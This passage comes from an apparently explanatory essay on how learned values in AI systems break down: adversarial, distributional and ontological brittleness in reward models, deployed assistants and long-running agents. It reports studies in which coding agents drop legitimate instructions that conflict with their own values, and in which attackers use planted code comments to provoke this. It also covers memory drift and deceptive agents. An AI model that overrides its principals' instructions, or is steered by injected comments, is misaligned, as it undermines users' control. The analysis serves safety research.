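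| **Deployed assistant:** adversarial | High, since some users will try | Fair, from attack tests | Partial, since new attacks appear | Mostly limited to one conversation, unless it has tools |
| Distributional | Certain | Fair, from complaints and varied audits | Possible, but often narrow | Small per case, large in total |
| Ontological | Low between updates | Poor if only old tests are run | Judgments on the new cases | Usually moderate |
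| **Long-running agent:** adversarial | High if it searches over plans | Poor for plans people can't check | Limits on search and outside checks | High |
| Distributional | Certain, and partly of its own making | Good for sudden failures, poor for drift | Reminders and a fixed record | Moderate to high |
| Ontological | Unknown, but greater with each revision | Poor | Hard, since someone must decide what the value now means | Potentially the highest |

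Adversarial brittleness is the greatest threat to a frozen reward model when another model is trained heavily against it. Shah also expected trouble in this case. Training keeps searching for outputs that score well, while the reward model's errors go uncorrected. This search also makes the outputs less like the labeled examples, so distributional brittleness contributes. Ontological brittleness matters little unless the reward model takes another model's internal state as input and engineers then update that other model.

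A deployed assistant that answers questions without searching over plans faces mostly distributional failures. Some users will attack it, and these attacks deserve attention if the assistant can send messages or move money. But far more people will ask ordinary questions that its developers didn't foresee. Each distributional failure is small and often visible, so Grace's argument is strongest here. The main danger is a rare failure repeated across very many conversations.

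Ontological brittleness deserves the most concern in a long-running agent that revises its own concepts, because it gives little warning and its effects last. It is not known to be the most likely kind. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that learns from experience can drift away from its intended behavior without a detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behavior diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, though that figure is only a rough estimate. An agent handling eighty residents a day would reach it in under two weeks.

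Such an agent still has the other two kinds of brittleness. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy. Violations tended to increase as the agents worked, particularly under pressure from comments in the code. An attacker who can edit the code could therefore invent a security problem to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' difficulty in holding a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk from deceptive agents, so making agents steadier could increase that risk.

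Memory can also change a value gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can weaken a recorded preference. Suppose a resident hates being woken before eight, and each weekly summary preserves 95% of the preference's strength from the week before. The change in any one week is too small to notice, but after a year only 7% of the original strength is left. The paper's remedy is to keep the original records unaltered and regularly check the agent's memory against them, which would reveal the accumulated loss.

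That check is enough for the resident who hates early mornings, because "woken before eight" still means what it did when she said it. But if she said she wants to be comfortable, and the agent has since learned to separate pain signals from distress, the agent can recover her word from the original record but not whether she meant freedom from pain signals or from distress.
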